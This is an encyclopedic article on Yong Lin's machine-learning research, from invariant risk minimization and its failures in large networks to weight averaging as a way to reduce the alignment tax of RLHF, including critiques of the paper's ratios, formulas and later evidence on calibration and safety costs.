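# Yong Lin's research on the alignment tax of RLHF and on model averaging

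## Yong Lin's career and early work on distribution shift

Yong Lin is a machine-learning researcher who studies how models behave in conditions that differ from their training. Lin's best-known paper in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, is about how language models get worse at things they could do before when they are trained to give answers people like. Its simple remedy is to average the model's weights (the numbers that make up the network) from before and after this training. Lin came to this work from an older problem, image classifiers that learn the wrong cue.

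### Career

Lin studied engineering at Zhejiang University from 2009 to 2016, and an early paper deals with energy losses in the sheaths of power cables. In 2017 Lin joined the Chinese technology company Alibaba as a machine-learning engineer, and has described learning there how much deep networks could do and how unstable they were in industrial use. Lin then did a PhD under Tong Zhang at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) from 2020 to 2024. In 2023 Apple chose Lin as one of 22 recipients of its PhD fellowship, which provides funding, a mentor at Apple and the chance of an internship, according to HKUST's *PhD Student LIN Yong Received Apple Scholars in AI/ML PhD Fellowship*.

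In 2024 Lin became a postdoc at Princeton Language and Intelligence, a research initiative at Princeton University, working with Chi Jin, Sanjeev Arora and Danqi Chen. Lin led the Goedel-Prover project on automated theorem proving there. On 7 November 2025 Jin announced that Lin was leaving for Thinking Machines Lab, an AI research and product company. Chen's Princeton home page lists Thinking Machines as Lin's first job after Princeton and Lin as "now at Meta TBD".

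Lin describes the aim of the research as trustworthy machine learning and names three strands. One is reasoning in formal languages, where a compiler can check every step. Another is alignment, meaning making language models helpful, harmless and honest. The oldest is robustness, such as getting a driving system trained on city roads to work on country roads. Lin does not appear to have made any public statement on AI risk or governance. Nearly all of Lin's work is joint, and all 18 of Lin's entries in ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, have co-authors.

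### RLHF, the alignment tax and model averaging

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually takes three steps. The first is instruction tuning, in which engineers train a language model on requests paired with good answers to produce the starting model. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm shifts the language model's weights toward higher scores, which produces the aligned model. Lin's paper on the subject also uses the term RLHF for rejection sampling, which trains the model on only the best-scored of several answers, and for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

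In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. People preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, the model OpenAI had started from, but its scores fell on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax and reduced it by mixing some of the original training text back in during RLHF. The term now refers to the loss of existing abilities that comes with RLHF, as measured on standard benchmarks.

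Model averaging needs no further training at all. Write θ0 for the weights of the starting model and θ for those of the aligned model. The averaged model has the weights

(1 − α)θ0 + αθ,

where the averaging ratio α is the aligned model's share, between 0 and 1. Take a toy network with two weights, (0.2, −1.0) before RLHF and (0.6, −0.4) after. With α = 0.25 the first weight becomes 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.30 and the second 0.75 × (−1.0) + 0.25 × (−0.4) = −0.85. A real model has billions of weights, and the same sum applies to each. Nothing in this arithmetic guarantees a usable model, since a network's answers do not change in proportion to its weights. That averaging works as well as it does needs explaining, and Lin's earlier research supplied part of the explanation.

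### Cows, camels and invariant risk minimization

That research dealt with distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets later, which researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD) data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pasture, and most of the camel pictures show desert. A network can do well on such pictures by telling green from beige, but it will then fail on a cow standing on a beach. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, meaning that it predicts the label everywhere. The background is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but may fail elsewhere.

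Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the data and minimizes the average error. Relying on grass lowers that error, so the network does it. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) instead keeps the data in separate sets called environments, which might come from different countries. Suppose cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% from another. If camels are as common as cows and stand on sand in the same proportions, a green background means "cow" with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. The best prediction from the background therefore changes between countries, while the best prediction from the animal's shape does not. This difference shows that the background is an unreliable cue, and pooling the pictures removes that evidence.

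More formally, the model consists of a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a label. IRM minimizes the sum of the errors Rₑ(w∘Φ) over the training environments e, on the condition that w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every one of them. Solving this exactly requires running one optimization inside another, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty and call this version IRMv1. For each environment, they compute the gradient of the error with respect to the classifier, which measures how much a small change to the classifier would reduce the error in that environment. They add the squared size of the gradient, times a constant λ, to the training error.

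In one of their examples, a variable X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The task is to predict Y in two environments where the variance of the noise differs, 10 in one and 20 in the other. A regression on both variables gives X₁ and X₂ weights of 1/11 and 10/11 in the first environment, and 1/21 and 20/21 in the second. A regression on X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both. This rule fits the training data less well, but it is the only one that still predicts Y well if someone sets X₂ to a million.

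*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a recent test of IRM on text classification, points out that the method depends on the spurious cue varying between environments. If exactly 85% of the cows stood on grass and 85% of the camels on sand in the pictures from every country, a model that relied on the background would incur no penalty. The theoretical results are also mixed. In *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Toyota and Fukumizu (2023) proved that under certain conditions a solution of the IRM problem minimizes the error in the worst environment. But in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) constructed a nonlinear model that has almost no penalty and matches the ideal invariant predictor on nearly all the training data, but behaves like the ERM solution on test data far enough from the training data.

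### Why IRM fails in large networks

By 2021, IRM had a poor record in practice. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the original IRM paper, had found the method less effective on deep networks, as had Lin, Qing Lian and Tong Zhang. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, attributed this mainly to overfitting. A large network can memorize its training data and bring the error to zero in every environment. Error cannot go below zero, so no other classifier can do better in any environment. The IRM condition then holds automatically, whether the network relies on the animal or the grass, and IRM becomes equivalent to ERM.

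They showed this on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two classes and two colors. Color matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test data. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so even a network that classified every digit correctly by shape would score about 75%. Lin and colleagues trained a network normally and computed the IRM penalty without applying it. The penalty rose at first, then vanished as the network memorized the data. At the end of training, changing the digits' color could still change 60–70% of the network's test predictions.

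Their remedy, Bayesian IRM, replaces the single best classifier for each environment with a probability distribution over plausible classifiers. It then penalizes a representation if the distribution for one environment fits that environment's data better than the distribution for the pooled data does. A single classifier can fit a handful of examples by luck, whereas a distribution carries its uncertainty along. The gain shows up when data are scarce. These are the test accuracies on Colored MNIST, in percent, by number of training images:

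| Method | 50,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.80 | 13.58 | 18.20 | 21.04 |
| IRMv1 | 67.45 | 58.67 | 35.60 | 26.19 |
| Bayesian IRM | 69.97 | 67.02 | 66.40 | 60.01 |
| ERM on images without the color cue | 72.45 | 69.45 | 66.99 | 64.15 |

The usual methods for reducing overfitting helped much less. With 10,000 images, IRMv1 reached 50.69% when weight decay and early stopping were combined. Colored digits are an easy case, though. On CifarMnist, where each image combines a photograph (the invariant cue) with a digit (the spurious one), Bayesian IRM reached 59.3%, compared with 83.7% for a network trained without the spurious cue.

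In *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) took a different approach, limiting how many weights the network may use at any point in training. Spurious and random features far outnumber invariant ones in a large network. If the limit is too low for the network to hold all of them, it can reach a low error only by using the invariant ones. On this account, pruning after training is too late, because the full-sized network may already have dropped the invariant features.

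On Colored MNIST with 50,000 images, Zhou and colleagues found that plain IRM's accuracy peaked at 68.5% with 160 units per hidden layer and fell to 60.2% with 640. Sparse IRM's accuracy rose from about 70% to 73.6% over the same range. They also trained a second network to predict the color from the first one's internal representation. It succeeded 89% of the time with IRM and 50% of the time, no better than chance, with Sparse IRM. CifarMnist was again hard, with an accuracy of 63.9%.

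The theory behind Sparse IRM is less secure than these results. Zhou and colleagues proved that, in a linear model, the method finds the invariant features if the cap equals their number. That number isn't known in advance, though the exact cap mattered little in the experiments. A later paper, *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity* (2025), claims to give the "first correct" finite-sample analysis of the method, which suggests that the 2022 proof is flawed. The diagnosis of overfitting has still had some practical use. *RELand* (2023), a project that estimates landmine risk, cites both of the earlier papers and uses a small model from the start.

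### Learning invariance without labelled environments

All of this assumes that someone has sorted the data into environments, which is often not the case. Several groups had proposed algorithms that infer the environments from the data, but Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that inputs and labels alone are not enough to identify them.

Their counterexample uses two yes-or-no cues, shape and color, in two possible worlds. In the first, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, while color agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, so shape is the invariant feature. In the second, color is invariant, agreeing 85% of the time in both environments, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. When the environments are merged in equal parts, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and color 85% in both worlds, and every combination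 of shape, color and label is equally common in the two. An algorithm given only the merged data must treat the two worlds alike, so it will misidentify the invariant feature in one of them.

In the experiment, EIIL, one of the algorithms that guess environments, scored 67.2% on Colored MNIST, where shape is the right cue, but 17.8% on a version where color is the right cue. IRM with the true environments scored 66.4% and 84.7%, respectively. EIIL's good result on the standard Colored MNIST benchmark came from a built-in assumption that happened to fit that dataset.

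Extra information about each example, such as when or where it was recorded, can help. The ZIN method uses this information to find the split of the data that makes the invariance penalty largest, and trains the model to keep the penalty small under that split. Lin and colleagues give two conditions for success. Given the invariant features, the extra information must provide no further information about the label. And for every spurious feature, some split based on the extra information must reveal that the feature is unstable. For feature selection and linear models only, they prove that the two conditions are sufficient and that the method fails if either is violated.

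On photographs of celebrities, where the task is to detect a smile and gender is the spurious cue, ordinary training got 47.6% accuracy in the worst test environment. ZIN did no better with one extra annotation per picture (such as whether the person looks young), but reached 67.3% with seven. IRM, which used the gender labels, reached 75.0%. ZIN's users need to know a good deal about the causes at work to choose the extra information well. In classifying land cover from satellite data, location worked better than climate (66.1% against 62.5% on unfamiliar regions), and Lin and colleagues attributed this to climate carrying information about the label itself.

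### From invariance to averaging

Lin's doctoral thesis, *Learning under distributional shift* (2023), acknowledges that even with the repairs, IRM could not reliably identify the invariant features in nonlinear models under large shifts and performed inadequately on large real-world datasets. Meanwhile, practitioners were getting excellent OOD results from ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks. These results conflicted with the reasoning behind IRM, which implied that ensembles should fail because each member is trained in the ordinary way and so relies on spurious features.

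Lin argues in the thesis that when the members of an ensemble rely on many different spurious features, each feature does less harm. If that is right, removing spurious features from a network is not the only way to make it robust, and it may not be the best one. Combining models was the obvious thing to study next. Averaging their weights produces a single network, which takes less compute to run than an ensemble of several.

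## Measuring the alignment tax and reducing it by averaging weights

Yong Lin and 16 co-authors applied weight averaging to language models in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, first posted in 2023 and published at the EMNLP conference in 2024. Yong Lin shares first authorship with Hangyu Lin, Wei Xiong and Shizhe Diao. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) wanted to know how much a model forgets during RLHF and which known remedy for forgetting reduces alignment the least.

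Most of the experiments use OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with three billion weights. It takes little compute to train, and its pretraining data are public, as one of the remedies requires. The team instruction-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had with ChatGPT, and called the result θ0. They then aligned θ0 by rejection sampling, using a public dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. In each of ten rounds, the latest version of the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model scored the answers, and the team fine-tuned that version on the best answer to each prompt.

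Lin and colleagues measured the tax as the drop in score from θ0 to the aligned model θ on seven benchmarks in three groups:

- **Common sense:** the share of correct answers on ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, PIQA and RACE. (RACE actually consists of reading passages from English exams.)
- **Reading comprehension:** SQuAD and DROP, scored by how far the words of the answer overlap with those of the reference answer.
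- **Translation:** French to English, scored by overlap with a human translation.

As the reward rose, performance on reading comprehension and translation fell throughout training, while performance on common sense improved at first and declined only later. A short training run tested only on common sense would therefore have shown no alignment tax.

### Comparing the remedies

Any remedy can eliminate the alignment tax by undoing the alignment, so remedies should be compared by their benchmark scores at the same level of reward. Lin and colleagues therefore ran each remedy at several strengths and compared the resulting Pareto fronts, the sets of best available trade-offs between reward and benchmark scores.

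| Remedy | How it works | Settings tested |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Keep the model from an earlier round | 2, 4, 6 or 8 rounds |
| Weight penalty | Penalize distance from θ0 during training | Five strengths for each of two distance measures |
| LoRA | Restrict the change in weights to small, low-rank matrices | Ranks from 16 to 512 |
| Distillation | Penalize output probabilities that differ from the starting model's | Three strengths |
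| KL penalty | Lower the reward as the distribution of answers moves away from the starting model's | Three strengths, with PPO only |
| Replay | Mix pretraining text into RLHF | 0.25 to 4 times the amount of alignment data |
| Model averaging | Mix the weights after training | α from 0 to 1 |

All of these methods reduced the tax, but they also lowered the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off between the two than nearly every other method that needs no pretraining data, including a variant that takes a moving average during training. It also takes much less compute to tune, because one pair of models can be averaged at any ratio, while each penalty strength requires a new training run. This gave averaging a slight advantage in the comparison, since each penalty was tried at only three to five strengths. A better-tuned penalty might have come closer.

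The KL penalty is part of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting, but model averaging gave a clearly better trade-off. The team could not test penalties weaker than 0.05 because training collapsed, with the model suddenly refusing to answer or stopping mid-sentence.

Replay, which is essentially OpenAI's remedy for InstructGPT, came closest to matching averaging. It did better on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. (In the introduction to their February 2024 version, Lin and colleagues credit averaging with the better reading comprehension, which contradicts the results in the same version.) They attribute replay's weaker results to the replayed text being a tiny sample of the pretraining data, so that some abilities hardly appeared in it. They give the sample as about 0.03% of the pretraining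 data in the appendix and about 0.01% in the main text, but both figures are too low for the largest setting. That setting used four times 400 million tokens, or 1.6 billion out of 1.2 trillion, which is about 0.13%. The 0.03% figure corresponds to a single portion of 400 million.

The correction does not weaken the argument much, since 0.13% is still very little. But a small random sample can still represent common kinds of text well, so the explanation is more convincing for rare abilities than for common sense. The practical objection to replay is stronger. Most developers do not release their pretraining data, and training on up to four times as much extra text is expensive. A company aligning its own model has the data, so the choice is less obvious in its case.

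### Averaging one block of layers at a time

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, processes text through a stack of layers, and nothing requires all of them to have the same averaging ratio. Lin and colleagues divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into an input block (layers 1–8), a middle block (9–17) and an output block (18–26). They then averaged one block and left the other two as they were in the aligned model. When they averaged the input block, for example, the three blocks had the weights

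αθ[1] + (1 − α)θ0[1], θ[2], θ[3],

where the number in brackets is the block.

The three blocks gave very different trade-offs. Averaging the input block raised both the benchmark scores and the reward, which the paper calls "magical". The higher benchmark scores are easy to understand, since averaging brings back some of the old weights, but the higher reward is odd because those weights come from a model not yet trained for reward. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the early layers hold basic features, such as representations of words, that serve both kinds of task, so mixing two versions enriches them.

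The pattern also appeared in models aligned with DPO and PPO. The trends were similar when the team tested a larger model with PairRM, a publicly available preference model that they had not trained. This suggests that the averaged model's results did not come merely from a weakness in the team's own reward model.

### Heterogeneous model averaging

If the blocks behave differently, separate ratios might work better than a single one. The team first tested this with hand-picked ratios, comparing a uniform ratio of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 with versions that lowered the ratio by 0.1 in the output block, or in both the middle and output blocks. Some of the uneven combinations beat the uniform ones on all three groups of benchmarks.

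Heterogeneous model averaging (HMA), which the February 2024 version calls adaptive model averaging, automates the search:

1. Choose an overall ratio α and divide the layers into K blocks, normally three. Each block k gets its own ratio αₖ, and the mean of the ratios must equal α.
2. Have the aligned model answer prompts from the RLHF training set. Take the 5,000 answers with the highest rewards and sample about 2,000 of them.
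3. Build the averaged model and adjust the ratios, leaving both sets of original weights untouched, so that the averaged model gives those 2,000 answers the highest possible probability.

With α = 0.4, step 3 might produce ratios of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. It maximizes the average of log π(a|x) over the sampled prompts x and answers a, where π is the averaged model. This is a stand-in for maximizing the reward directly, which would require running reinforcement learning again. The mean of the ratios must stay fixed at α because the aligned model wrote the answers. Without that constraint, the search would tend to push every ratio toward 1 and return the aligned model.

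HMA uses no data from the abilities it is supposed to protect. Lin and colleagues regard this as its main advantage over AdaMerging, an existing method that fits a ratio for every layer to a chosen task. When they gave AdaMerging reading-comprehension data, it did little to preserve common sense. But without such data, HMA does not measure forgetting. It assumes that two models with the same mean ratio forget about equally, which is only roughly true. When the team increased the number of blocks from three to six and nine, the reward rose and reading comprehension fell, which they attributed to overfitting. HMA still improved on plain averaging at all three settings, and the three-block version did so for models trained with rejection sampling, DPO and PPO.

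### The recommended ratio and the 7B results

Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which they say reduces the tax "without sacrificing any alignment performance". But their formula defines α as the aligned model's share, so this model is 80% starting model. Their implementation notes are consistent with the formula, since averaging starts at the instruction-tuned model and ends at the model after RLHF. Keeping all of the alignment after moving only a fifth of the way toward the aligned model would be surprising. The claim is much more plausible if 0.2 is the starting model's share, and some figures or code may have used the ratio in that sense, but Lin and colleagues do not say so.

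The equation for fitting HMA's ratios divides each provisional ratio by the sum of all of them and multiplies by α, so the ratios add up to α, although their mean is supposed to equal α. With three blocks and α = 0.2, the equation as printed gives a mean ratio of 0.067, so the result would be about 93% starting model. A missing factor of K, the number of blocks, would explain the discrepancy, but the range the paper gives for the individual ratios also follows from the equation as printed. Anyone using the method should try a range of ratios on their own model rather than copy the 0.2.

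The ambiguity affects the main test on a larger model, Zephyr-7B-β. Its developers made this seven-billion-weight chat model by training an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B with DPO. Using PairRM as the judge, Lin and colleagues found that averaging again produced a good Pareto front and that HMA improved on it. They then had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with its own on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts. HMA with α = 0.2 raised Zephyr's win rate from 8.10% to 9.32% and its reading-comprehension score from 37.47 to 38.93. On Zephyr-7B-Gemma, a similar model built on Google's Gemma-7B, the win rate rose from 11.3% to 11.5%.

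On 805 prompts, a gain of 1.22 points is about ten extra wins, and 0.2 points is one or two. The second result is best read as no change, which still counts in the method's favor because the aim was to recover lost abilities without losing alignment. But to save money the team ran the GPT-4 test at only one ratio, and compared HMA only with the original Zephyr, so the test gives no evidence that separate ratios are better than a single one.

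### Later evidence on what averaging costs

Other groups have confirmed that averaging reduces the tax, but they also find drawbacks. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, found that interpolating between the models before and after RLHF lowers both the tax and the reward. They therefore moved the merging into training, steering every optimization step toward the direction in which instruction tuning had changed the model. They report higher rewards and a lower tax on Qwen and LLaMA models with 1.8 to 8 billion weights.

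The most detailed later test concerns calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, argue that the alignment tax should include the loss of calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, post-training raised the Gemma-3 models' mean confidence from around 40% to over 90% without a matching gain in accuracy. Hu and colleagues then merged the models from before and after post-training. Unlike Lin's team, they used the pretrained model, before any instruction tuning, and mostly interpolated along an arc instead of a straight line.

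These are their results for Gemma-3-12B. All figures are percentages except the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Share of the aligned model | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Calibration error (MMLU-Pro) | Hard math (MATH Level 5) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Safety (ToxiGen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 0.02 | 16.3 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
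| 0.2 | 43.9 | 0.13 | 26.6 | 26.6 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 43.0 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| 0.8 | 42.1 | 0.40 | 52.9 | 67.1 | 58.1 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 55.1 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 0.53 | 55.8 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

On the knowledge questions, the half-and-half model scores higher than both of the models it averages and halves the calibration error. Hu and colleagues emphasize this result and found that the gain grows with model size, to more than four points for the 12B and 27B models. But the half-and-half model loses 13 points on hard math and 30 on following instructions. At a share of 0.2, the model loses nearly all the instruction-following ability that post-training had added. This is another reason to doubt the literal reading of Lin's α = 0.2, although Lin's starting model could already follow instructions, so less of that ability would have been lost.

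Safety is the bigger worry. Mixing in 10% of the pretrained model cut the score on ToxiGen, a test involving toxic language, from 86.4 to 58.2, and on Qwen2.5-7B from 82.8 to 58.1. Hu and colleagues reply that no merged model is less safe than the pretrained model, which anyone can already download, but every Qwen merge scored slightly below the pretrained Qwen's 60.3. Their argument would also do little to reassure a company whose customers were using a merged model.

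It is unknown whether Lin's version of averaging has the same weakness. A starting model trained on ChatGPT's answers has probably learned some safe behavior, which averaging could preserve. But the reward in Lin's experiments combines helpfulness and harmlessness in one number, so a gain in helpfulness could hide a loss of safety, and the AlpacaEval comparison tested helpfulness.

Merging can also cause damage that average scores don't show. In *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) tested three popular merging methods on sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Merging sometimes caused parts of the text to break down even when overall performance appeared to improve. They studied merging as a way to steer models toward different human preferences, and some of their merges extrapolated beyond the original models,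 which is riskier than averaging between two. Hu and colleagues, for example, saw Gemma's instruction-following fall to 10.3% when they doubled the change made by post-training. Still, multiple-choice accuracy would not reveal this problem, so someone needs to read a merged model's longer answers before it goes into use.

### How large the tax is in newer models

Lin measured only models with roughly three to seven billion weights, using benchmarks from 2014 to 2020. None of those benchmarks tests programming or long mathematical reasoning, which developers now train for directly. Post-training can produce a large net gain on such tasks, as the math column above shows. Hu and colleagues found that calibration got much worse in every model, while MMLU-Pro scores changed little: Gemma-3-1B gained 3.0 points, Gemma-3-12B lost 2.6, and the Qwen2.5 models changed by less than a point.

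Lin's team measured the tax from the instruction-tuned model, so their figures exclude any ability lost during instruction tuning, before RLHF began, and averaging back to that model cannot restore it. In *Disperse-Then-Merge*, Fu, Cai and colleagues found that scores on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks tend to fall in the later stages of instruction tuning. They suspect that biases in the training data cause this, so they split the data into portions, train a separate model on each and merge the results.

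In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) also focused on data, studying forgetting under DPO. They sorted pairs of preferred and rejected answers by how strongly the starting model already favored one over the other. If the model favors the preferred answer, it has little left to learn, but training changes its weights anyway. If it strongly favors the rejected answer, only a large change will reverse that preference. Training on the group with the lowest risk score reduced the model's general ability by 0.08 points, while training on the fourth group reduced it by 0.84 points. The model's accuracy at telling preferred from rejected answers rose by 3.33 points in both cases.

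Preference pairs whose answers differed greatly in length also caused more forgetting. DPO adds up log-probabilities over all the words of an answer, so length alone can dominate the training signal. Forgetting was 0.38 points in the group with the smallest length risk and 1.77 in the third group. The last feature, vocabulary overlap between the preference data and general benchmarks, had no clear relation to forgetting, though groups with more overlap tended to bring smaller gains in alignment. Kim and colleagues combine the three features into one risk score and discard the riskiest pairs before training. The weights could still be averaged after training, since averaging requires only the two finished models.

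In these tests the tax was real but below two points, and much of it was avoidable. The tests cover only DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers. PPO and the rejection sampling in Lin's main experiments train a model on answers it has just written, as does much of today's large-scale reinforcement learning. None of these later papers isolates how much a current model forgets under that kind of training. Hu and colleagues compared models before and after all of post-training, so their comparison also includes the effects of instruction tuning.

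## Why averaging helps, and its later use in theorem proving

In image classification, the average of two models can be more accurate than either one. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied this with WiSE-FT, an existing method that averages the weights of a pretrained image classifier and a fine-tuned copy of it. The classifier was CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, and the copy was CLIP after further training on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. The team tested all three models on five variants of ImageNet, which include sketches and objects in unusual poses. CLIP classified 58.1% of the images correctly, the fine-tuned copy 53.8% and the averaged model 63.0%.

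The averaged model was right on many pictures that both originals got wrong, so it did more than combine their correct answers. Some of these successes could be accidents, since averaging weights changes a network's answers in unpredictable ways. Lin and colleagues estimated how many were accidents from the reverse case, pictures that both originals got right and the averaged model got wrong, which made up about 0.5% of every dataset. A substantial share of the successes remained after they subtracted this. The correction is rough, because the originals probably favored their answers by smaller margins on pictures they both got wrong, so a random change could alter those answers more easily.

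### How two wrong answers average to a right one

Suppose that in the training pictures cows stand on grass, camels have brown fur, and dogs are black and indoors. Two classifiers both use the animal's shape, but one also uses the background and the other the fur. Both then see a brown dog on grass and give these scores:

| Classifier | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
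| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The classifiers are wrong in different directions, so averaging them halves each error and leaves the evidence from the shape intact. In the thesis, Lin argued for this approach, which keeps the spurious features but varies them, as the alternative to invariant risk minimization.

The formal version has three classes, and each feature adds one point to the score of one class. An invariant feature always adds its point to the correct class. A spurious feature does so with probability 1 − p and otherwise adds its point to one of the three classes at random, so each wrong class gets the point with probability p/3. At p = 0.9, a severe shift, that probability is 0.3.

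Take a classifier with two invariant and three spurious features. The right class starts with two points, so the classifier can fail in two ways:

- All three spurious features point to the same wrong class, which wins by three points to two. This happens 2 × 0.3³ = 5.4% of the time.
- Two spurious features point to one wrong class and the third points to the other. This produces a tie 6 × 0.3³ = 16.2% of the time, and the classifier loses half of the ties, or 8.1%.

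The total error is 13.5%, or 5p³/27 in general. Proposition 1 in the main text gives p³/9, or 8.1%, which matches the error from ties alone, but the proof in the appendix and the team's simulation both support 13.5%.

Adding a second classifier with two other invariant features and three other spurious ones gives the right class four points from the start, so at least four of the six spurious features must point to the same wrong class to force a tie. The error falls to 2p⁵/81 + 17p⁶/729, or 2.7%, because enough features are much less likely to fail in the same direction at once, even though each one is no more reliable than before.

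The benefit depends on the second classifier being reasonably good. If it has learned no invariant features, the combination can be worse than the first classifier alone.

### Averaging weights and averaging outputs

In this example, averaging the two classifiers' weights gives the same result as averaging their output scores. The results differ when the classifiers share features. Averaging outputs counts a shared feature twice as much as an unshared one. Averaging weights counts it four times as much, because the feature is doubled once in the part of the model that selects features and again in the part that turns them into scores.

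That extra emphasis helps if the shared features are mostly invariant. Lin and colleagues conjecture that they usually are, because models have few invariant features to choose from and many spurious ones. This would explain why averaging weights often works better than averaging outputs on unfamiliar data. Their evidence is indirect. Averaging weights was better on the ImageNet variants, where CLIP and its fine-tuned copy have both learned useful features of the objects. It was no better on datasets of scenes, cars, textures and food, for which the copy had probably learned little from training on ImageNet.

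For a cleaner test of diversification, they built MultiColorMNIST, in which each picture contains a handwritten digit and 32 colored patches. The color of every patch matches the digit perfectly in training, but in testing each match fails with probability p. At p = 0.70, two separately trained networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and averaging the two networks gave 78.6%. In a further run, averaging 16 networks raised accuracy to 86.8%. They then made all 32 patches in a picture identical, leaving only one spurious cue to learn. Accuracy stayed at about 37.4% however many networks they averaged.

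This is good evidence that different cues matter, but the team averaged the models' outputs here, not their weights. Averaging weights normally requires models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and the team had no such models for these pictures. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from scratch usually produces a model that performs close to random guessing. The clearest demonstration of the theory therefore doesn't test weight averaging, the method Lin later used on language models.

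### Overconfidence and BANG

Averaging also works badly when one model is much more confident than the other. If the second classifier's scores for the brown dog were five times as large, (2, 0, 3), the average would be (1.2, 0.3, 1.5) and the answer would be "camel". WiSE-FT has this problem. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an earlier network misclassified them, the fine-tuned copy of CLIP was right 37% of the time but its average confidence was over 70%. CLIP itself was well calibrated. On some of the variants, the fine-tuned copy dominated the average so strongly that, on pictures only one of the two models got right, the averaged model did worse than the better of the two.

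The remedy, balanced averaging (BANG), uses two existing training techniques to make the fine-tuned model less confident before averaging. Label smoothing replaces a target of 100% "dog" with, say, 90%, and spreads the rest over the other classes. Mixup trains the model on blends of two pictures, with their labels blended in the same proportions. With both, average accuracy on the five variants rose from 63.0% to 64.9%, and accuracy on ImageNet itself barely changed.

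Some of that gain could come from averaging a better model, since the two techniques also raised the fine-tuned copy's own accuracy from 53.8% to 56.6%. To check, the team gave the ordinary fine-tuned copy a smaller share of the average. This reached 64.1%, so balance seems to account for more than half of the improvement. However, they chose the best share separately for each test dataset, which inflates the result. Post-training can also make language models overconfident, as the Gemma-3 results showed, so averaging them could produce the same imbalance.

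### From one task to two

The theory so far concerns one task under changing conditions. RLHF involves two tasks, because the starting model is better at the benchmarks and the aligned model is better at earning reward. Lin and colleagues extended the theory to two tasks in the alignment-tax paper. Their Proposition 5.1 compares two extremes, tasks with exactly the same labels and tasks with no labels in common. The two models use n features each and have m in common, and every feature fails with probability p.

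If the tasks have no labels in common, averaging brings no gain, because what one model has learned says nothing about the other's labels. If the labels are the same, the gain in accuracy is

F(√2(1 − p)n / √(n + m)) − F((1 − p)√n),

where F is a function that rises with its argument. The first term is the accuracy of the averaged model and the second that of a single model. With n = 20 and p = 0.5, the argument for a single model is 2.24. For the averaged model it depends on how many features the two share:

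| Shared features | Formula in Proposition 5.1 | Earlier formula for averaging weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 10 | 2.58 | 2.24 |
| 20 | 2.24 | 2.24 |

The two columns differ because the proof uses the 2023 paper's formula for averaging outputs, although the proposition is supposed to describe averaging weights. With the formula for weights, the gain is already gone when the models share half of their features. It is still true that averaging helps most when the tasks are alike and the models rely on different features.

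Lin and colleagues apply this to the layers of a language model. They argue that the lowest layers hold features that serve both tasks. If so, averaging those layers should help most. But the theory describes a much simpler system, a linear classifier that picks from a fixed list of features assumed to be orthogonal, or non-overlapping. A language model writes text and builds up its features through many layers. They also assume that the lower layers are similar across tasks, and support this with earlier research on what different layers of a network detect.

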